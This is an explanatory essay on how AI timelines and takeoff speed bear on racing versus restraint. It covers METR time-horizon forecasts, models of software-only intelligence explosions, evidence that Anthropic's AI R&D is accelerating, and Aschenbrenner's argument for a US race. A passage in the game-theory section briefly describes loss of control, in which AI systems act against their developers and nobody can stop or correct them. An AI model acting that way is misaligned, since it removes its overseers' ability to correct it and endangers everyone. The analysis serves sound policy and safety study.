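# How AI timelines and takeoff speed affect the choice between racing and restraint

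## What do timelines, takeoff speed, racing and restraint mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields. A handful of companies in the United States and China say they want to build AGI, and some governments now treat the prospect as a question of national power. Anyone who takes the prospect seriously has to decide whether to try to build AGI first or hold back, and whether to hold back alone or only if rivals do the same.

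Beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed strongly affect the choice between racing and restraint. A timeline is the expected time until AGI or superintelligence exists. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People who want to race and people who want to stop often start from the same beliefs, that AGI is close and that AI will advance very fast once it arrives.

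The definition of AGI is not settled. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a higher bar than doing human work and closer to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting for the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately forecasting a less capable system, and the less capable the system, the longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence. So even if two forecasters agreed on every future event and its date, the one with the lower bar for AGI would report a shorter timeline and a slower takeoff.

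### Takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic scale of takeoff speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the research group AI Impacts summarizes it, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Parliaments would not have time to meet during a fast takeoff.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, and his reasoning starts from a simple equation, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

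rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, the effort grows only as fast as they can hire staff and buy hardware. At some point, which Bostrom calls crossover, the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Each gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next one, and this feedback loop is the intelligence explosion.

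Whether intelligence explodes depends on recalcitrance, the denominator of the fraction. Suppose that after crossover the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant and faster than exponentially if it falls. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is only linear.

The guide's author was not persuaded that crossover is near human level, and used Google as an example. If Google made searching 10% faster, and its employees spent perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop would be too small to notice. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world, and the writer Kevin Kelly argued that faster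 thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes.

The loop looks less hypothetical than it did in 2014. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its AI agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. The figure is OpenAI's own, and the added output may not speed up progress by the same amount.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that somebody will build slightly worse AGI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. In his view, slightly worse AGI would already transform the economy and give its owners military capabilities almost as great as those from AGI itself. He also proposed that takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles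 within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. At 3% a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double.

Economic output is a convenient measure of takeoff speed, but it can mislead. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up a tiny part of the economy until it is nearly transformative. Output then jumps late, so the takeoff fails Christiano's test even though the technology improved gradually. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoids some of this problem by measuring the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Cotra prefers to count how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries,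 materials and robotics would make in each calendar year.

The boundaries have also moved since Bostrom drew them, and much of what people now call a slow takeoff would be moderate on his scale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, call a takeoff of days, weeks or months fast and one of years or decades slow. A workable convention close to theirs is to call anything up to about a year fast and several years or more slow.

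### How soon, how fast and how continuous

People confuse a third property, continuity, with timelines and takeoff speed. Progress is continuous if it has no sudden jumps, so that a slightly weaker system precedes each new one. Continuous progress can still be very fast.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "slow". Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many, which is mainly a contrast in continuity. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the forum writer Raemon reports having long read "slow takeoff" as a claim about calendar time, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner on average, because AI helps to build better AI at every stage, whereas in a sharp takeoff it contributes little to its own development until near the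 end. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point by overlaying the two curves to show that the gradual one is higher everywhere. A forecast of "slow takeoff" therefore doesn't mean that officials have plenty of time.

Timelines and takeoff speed are related. Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for fully automated science. But a short or long timeline could still come with a fast or slow takeoff, and these four combinations leave rivals in quite different positions.

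| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Rivals have years to react to increasingly powerful systems, but they must begin with the safety methods and diplomatic channels that already exist. | Whoever leads when takeoff begins may stay ahead for good, and neither safety researchers nor diplomats have had long to prepare. |
| **Long timeline** | There is time to prepare before AGI and time to adjust after it, although many more countries and companies may have joined the contest by then. | Governments have years to prepare but little visible reason to hurry, and the decisive stretch may be over before they can respond. |

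Most safety researchers would prefer a slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that in a slow takeoff researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with, public concern would bring in far more people and money, and competitors would have time to catch up, so the balance of power would change less. The textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA adds that developers could correct faulty safety measures before AI became much more powerful. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that strategists should push for a slow takeoff, but technical researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because much less safety work will get done in that case and each extra piece of it will matter more.

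### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* sets the threshold at "complete world domination" and notes that reaching it depends on what everyone else has. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The ability to threaten destruction may also fall far short of this threshold.

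Takeoff speed determines how much advantage a lead gives, where a lead is the number of months one developer or country is ahead of the next. Cotra argues that if AI compresses centuries of weapons research into a short period, a six-month lead could be enough for whoever holds it to impose their will on everyone else. If AI instead adds half a percentage point to economic growth, the same lead gives about as much advantage as a good product cycle.

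Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues against loose talk of "winning". Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants gained no lasting dominance, and every developed country now has electricity. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly less stealthy planes. Nuclear weapons were different because there was no slightly worse version, such as a bomb that destroys half a city. On this account, AI resembles the stealth bomber unless takeoff is so fast that a side six months behind could find overnight that the other has fusion power and starships.

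Even the American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage. It helped to end a war but lapsed within a few years. It was a first-mover advantage, which is whatever the first to build something gains over the second. Much of the case for racing could rest on the weaker claim that the winner would gain an advantage of this kind.

### From racing to restraint

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to be first, and accepting less safety as a result. Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or pausing development, alone or by agreement. Most real proposals fall between these extremes.

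Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took the full-speed position when he told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 that "America Must Win the AI War." A more cautious racer tries to stay ahead of rivals, then uses the lead for safety work instead of further capability. A developer six months ahead could use four of those months for testing and still finish first, provided that it has measured its lead correctly.

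Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar schedule. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. For many settings of his models, the best policy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, as reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

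Agreed pacing goes further because it also binds rivals. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit how fast they increase their computing power. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow as it approaches systems that can improve themselves. Fortune reported that by September 2026 the company's chief scientist was calling for voluntary slowdowns by AI companies and mandatory safety rules.

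A moratorium is the most extreme form of restraint, under which nobody develops AI beyond some limit until certain conditions are met. OpenAI has rejected a permanent moratorium as neither possible nor desirable. Any such agreement must account for breakout, in which a party that had agreed to hold back suddenly rushes to build superintelligence. It also needs a window for negotiation, a period when rivals take the danger seriously enough to bargain and a deal can still take effect in time.

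### Two games

In two simple game theory models of the choice, sides A and B each choose restraint or racing without knowing what the other will do. The numbers rank each side's results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's listed first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
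|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Reassurance does not help, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. Both will hold back only if something changes the payoffs, such as penalties or the prospect of later retaliation.

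In a coordination game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to.

| Coordination game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here mutual restraint is the best result for both sides, and the only reason to race is fear that the other side will. If the numbers measure how much each side benefits as well as rank the outcomes, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections and credible promises can therefore help a great deal, by making each side more confident that the other will hold back.

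The tables differ only in whether a side would rather win a race against a rival that holds back or have both sides hold back. A country is in the first game if it expects superintelligence to obey it and deliver a decisive strategic advantage, because it will then prefer to win. A country that fears loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them, may see little benefit in winning, which puts it in the second game. Formal race models add probabilities of victory and disaster to these payoffs.

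### How the vocabulary reached Washington

American officials worried about Chinese AI before they worried about AGI. In 2017, China's State Council published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021, a US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was not prepared enough. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

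Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" then became popular ideas in policy circles. If AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first, the United States had to stop China from getting it first, and the way to do that was to limit China's access to chips. The article traces the ideas to Schmidt and to research organisations such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both of which Open Philanthropy funded. It also points to two 2024 essays. In one, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that allied countries scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. In the other, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China.

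Transformer is arguing that the industry has oversold the race, and its main funder is Open Philanthropy under a new name. In its chronology, the first big export controls came before most of official Washington had started using the AGI vocabulary, which limits how much that vocabulary can explain.

The Trump administration continued to treat AI as a race but largely stopped treating AGI as imminent. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven ...", and David Sacks, then its AI czar, defined victory as a world running on American technology. Anyone who defines victory that way has much less reason to deny China chips, and Sacks argued for letting Chinese AI systems run on American chips.

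## How soon and how fast do forecasters expect AGI to arrive?

Forecasts made in 2026 put AGI anywhere from 2028 to 2050 or later. The early dates rest mostly on tests of how well AI does software work, and the main doubt about them is whether that skill carries over to other mental work. Takeoff speed is harder to forecast because it depends on how much AI accelerates AI research, and outsiders have only recently been able to examine that effect inside a leading company.

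### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit, runs the test that forecasters rely on most. It pays skilled programmers to do software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the programmers it times are more like new hires than people who know the project well, and that the tasks are self-contained, with results a computer can check.

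*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, though it later corrected an error that had inflated some recent values. Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months.

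AI's current time horizon is now less certain than its growth rate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's data file, reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gives it a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Starting from 12 hours, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027 at the newer four-month doubling time and in spring 2028 at the older seven-month one. But across the confidence interval, the four-month forecast alone ranges from August 2026 to October 2027, so the error in this one measurement matters as much as the choice of trend.

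The intervals are so wide because METR has few very long tasks, and for many of those it can only guess how long a person would need. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this made her forecast look far too conservative, although she did not take the exact number literally. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

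The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so this unevenness cannot explain the growth in horizons since models passed 30 minutes.

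METR revised its tests in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

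### Dates for AGI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update brought the group's dates slightly closer. The first version of the group's model used METR's horizons to estimate how much more progress an automated coder would need, so doubts about the horizons apply to that forecast too.

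In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, which would be a milestone on the way to AGI.

Broader panels expect AGI later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, assuming that it does, put its arrival at 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, put it at 2047. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the date by which it is more likely than not would be later. The institute also sets a very high bar for AGI. AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly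 non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date.

In July 2026, the median forecasts on the public forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |
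| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Forecasters define AGI differently, which explains a good part of this spread. On Metaculus alone, changing the definition moves the date by four years. But definitions can explain the whole gap between 2028 and 2050 only if AI takes about two decades to go from replacing software engineers to outperforming the best professionals at everything else, which would be a slow takeoff. If takeoff is fast, these milestones arrive close together, and the forecasters disagree about when that will happen.

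The experts' forecasts may also be out of date. They answered in April and May 2026, before most of this year's evidence on automated research. The institute has noted, in connection with *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But benchmarks mostly cover tasks with checkable answers, and an expert who expects slow progress on everything else could get every benchmark forecast wrong and still be right about 2050.

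### When would faster research sustain itself?

A software-only intelligence explosion would happen on existing chips, through better algorithms. Bostrom's equation leaves recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, as an unknown. Economists can quantify it with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power.

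Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the research it gets through each day. Then:

time for the next doubling = (2^(1/*r*) / 2) × time for the last doubling

The numerator is the research needed for the next doubling as a multiple of what the last one needed, and the denominator is 2 because the AI workforce now works twice as fast. If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice the research, so it takes the same time and growth stays exponential. If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs only 1.4 times the research, so the doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, and in theory infinitely many fit into 41 months. If *r* is one half, the next doubling needs four times the research, so the explosion fizzles out, with doublings taking 12, 24 and 48 months.

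The dividing line is therefore *r* = 1. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* traces a version of this model to Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

The need for computing power makes the condition stricter, because researchers use chips to test their ideas. In a common simplification, research output is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research output by only about 1.4, and *r* has to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. If extra labour substitutes for experiments less easily than this formula assumes, additional AI researchers eventually add little because they are waiting for chips.

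In practice, the supply of computing power is growing quickly. World Commerce Review cites an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. While this growth continues, a feedback loop too weak to cause explosive progress on its own could still produce very fast progress.

AI might also help with only the easier part of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. Once it has picked those, adding more robots of the same height does not help. A METR test fits this picture. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and The Decoder reports that they made only small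 further gains. More capable models would do better, so the result mostly shows the limits of AI models in spring 2026.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors try to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They find that AI speeds up research, but not yet enough for the speed-up to keep growing by itself. In a METR note on the paper, two of them (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain relationship is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable. They considered possible bottlenecks in data, chips and experiments, found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

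### Is AI research already speeding up?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR staff work inside the company for eleven weeks up to late October 2026. The METR staff saw results from unreleased models, reviewed data on computing power and headcount, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

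METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's pace of improvement on that index rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

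Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes several weaknesses that METR listed in its own analysis. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

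Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company doing so gains from appearing to make fast progress. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

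Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling a company's overall progress requires a much larger boost to its researchers' labour. If half of earlier progress came from more training compute and half from better software, software must advance three times as fast to double the total while compute grows as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. She squares this number because experiments need chips as well as people, which gives a four- to ninefold boost to researchers' labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she guesses that the boost must now be around tenfold.

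In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a boost of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence and had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May 2026 for its small sample and framing. Cotra's chain of reasoning also magnifies any error at the start. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the same steps with an even split give a boost of about threefold instead of ninefold.

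Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would require the boost from AI to keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find, and one year of faster progress cannot establish that it will. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the result unsurprising but conceded that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump in spring 2026. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on models the public has not seen.

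Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is twice the fastest pace reached before AI contributed much. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

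The companies' other figures are self-reported and harder to interpret. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. But research involves more than coding. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considers the case where none of the other work can be sped up. If coding took half of researchers' time in that case, even instant coding would at most double their output.

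OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' success rates on actual research work. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

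These numbers are much lower than one would expect from METR's chart. In October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of two- to four-hour tasks, eight months after METR measured a 12-hour horizon for a rival's model. The writer Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and the AI 2027 forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

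Naam is persuasive about how well agents perform but less so about how fast they are improving. By October, OpenAI's agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks than they had on two- to four-hour tasks in March. At that modest rate of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Their performance on real research may therefore lag the benchmarks by a year or more and still be improving quickly. High reliability, which a company needs before it can leave agents unsupervised, seems to be coming more slowly.

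OpenAI has also published how well its models predict unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the predictions barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. This pattern is consistent with accelerating progress, though the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The measure also leaves out later training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025.

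### What could a government reasonably believe?

A government weighing this evidence in late 2026 could reasonably expect AI to take over most software engineering at the leading companies between 2027 and the early 2030s. It could reasonably expect AGI between 2028 and the 2050s, with a central guess in the 2030s. It would have to dismiss both the METR trend and the acceleration at Anthropic to put the chance of AGI by 2030 below 5%. An estimate above 75% would require assuming that AI's judgment and reliability will improve as fast as its coding has.

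Estimates of takeoff speed vary just as widely. If *r* is well above the dividing line and chips are not a tight constraint, AI could go from doing nearly all AI research to far surpassing people in less than a year. The same transition could take a decade or more if experiments, chips or judgment slow progress.

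## Why do short timelines and a fast takeoff strengthen the case for racing?

The case for racing assumes that AGI is near, that progress will be very fast once it is close, that a small lead will therefore become a large gap in capability, that this gap will let the leader dominate everyone else, and that the rival will not stop. Someone who accepts all five claims will see holding back unilaterally as a kind of surrender.

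A short timeline makes the present lead matter, because whoever is ahead today will probably still be ahead when AGI arrives. A fast takeoff makes that lead more valuable. If AGI were 30 years away, or takeoff were slow, a country would risk less by waiting.

Advocates of racing often add that slowing AI development would also slow safety research, because safety researchers may learn most from the most capable systems and may need them as assistants. On this view, racing harms safety less than it seems to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes this point in its reconstruction of the argument for racing, which it goes on to reject.

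### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument most fully in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, which is earlier than most forecasters now expect. Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

He makes his case for a fast takeoff in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expected AI companies to have tens of millions of chips by 2027, enough to generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that is the output of well over 100 million people working around the clock. Even with half the chips set aside for experiments, he estimates that there would be about 100 million automated researchers, compared with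 the few hundred human researchers at a leading company at the time.

Human researchers had been making algorithms about three times as efficient every year. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could do ten years of that work in one, making algorithms 100,000 times as efficient. He compared this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AI that was already as good as an expert.

He considers the shortage of chips for experiments the most serious obstacle. He replies that automated researchers would waste far fewer chips, since they could check every line of code before a run and predict many results without one. He also estimates whether the feedback loop would sustain itself. Algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years, while the number of researchers at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. This implies that *r*, the return on research effort, is about 2. That is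 enough for growth to accelerate if chips are not a constraint, but only borderline if their supply is fixed. The estimate also attributes gains to researchers that came partly from having more chips for experiments.

Aschenbrenner's fallback argument is stronger. Even if the feedback loop dies out, the one-time jump from a few hundred researchers to 100 million automated ones could still speed up progress sharply. If research output rises with the square root of labour, a million times as many researchers on the same chips would do a thousand times as much research, and he needs only a tenfold speed-up. The fallback fails if a shortage of chips soon leaves the extra researchers idle. METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic in autumn 2026, far below tenfold, but people were still doing much of the research there.

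### How much is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose two developers improve at the same rate and one is some months ahead of the other. The ratio between their capabilities is then:

ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times |
| 22 days (Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold year) | 7 times | 320 times |

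Aschenbrenner measures capability as effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. On that measure, GPT-4 was about 100,000 times GPT-2. Counted in doublings, a 64-fold gap is a little over a third of that jump and a 2.8-fold gap is less than a tenth, so a ratio of 64 does not mean 64 times the power.

The gap also lasts only as long as the fast growth does. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and capability doubles every four months until AI takes over the research, then every month after that. When the leader reaches this point, it is 2.8 times as capable as its rival. By the time the rival gets there six months later, the leader is 64 times as capable. If the leader then hits a plateau, the rival will draw level in another six months. To make its advantage permanent, the leader has to act before the gap closes.

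### From a capability gap to dominance

In the "The Free World Must Prevail" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the military advantage of better technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years, won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

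He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors could find the quietest nuclear submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable missile launchers, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A country with these technologies could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, which today lets a weaker power resist a stronger one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the possible result as a change from anarchy to hierarchy in international relations. It adds that at most one party could win such a race, and that the winner might not be the United States.

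The Gulf War is better evidence for the value of a lead of years than a lead of months. If a century of progress takes ten years, a six-month lead equals five years of weapons development, and a gap like the one in 1991 would take two or three years to open. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, but he bases this on what the first superintelligent systems could do almost at once, especially hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and the Gulf War is not evidence either way.

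### Would the rival stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the racers' view that the United States would fall behind if it stopped and China continued. It quotes the think tank AEI's warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Aschenbrenner assumed that China would make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what AGI meant. He expected it to mass-produce older-generation chips that would still be good enough. He thought it could also steal the algorithms and outbuild the United States in electricity, since it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has. He dismissed a treaty as too easy to break, so he saw staying ahead as the remaining option. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he predicted some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Later in 2024, a commission that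 advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, he expected the US government to become much more protective, but it loosened its export controls. This is a reason for caution about the last premise, which is a forecast of what another government will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the forecast can be self-fulfilling. A country that races because it is certain its rival will race may give the rival a reason to start.

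### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a more restrained version of the argument. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two possible outcomes. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't get the capabilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington does little and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

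If capability doubles every four months, a lead of 12 to 24 months means 8 to 64 times the capability, while a three-month lead means 1.7 times. Anthropic also expects a lead in chips to compound, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models then help build their successors.

But Anthropic expects a continuing struggle with no finish line, in which political stability, adoption at home and sales abroad also matter. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. It mostly describes a first-mover advantage, though a very large one.

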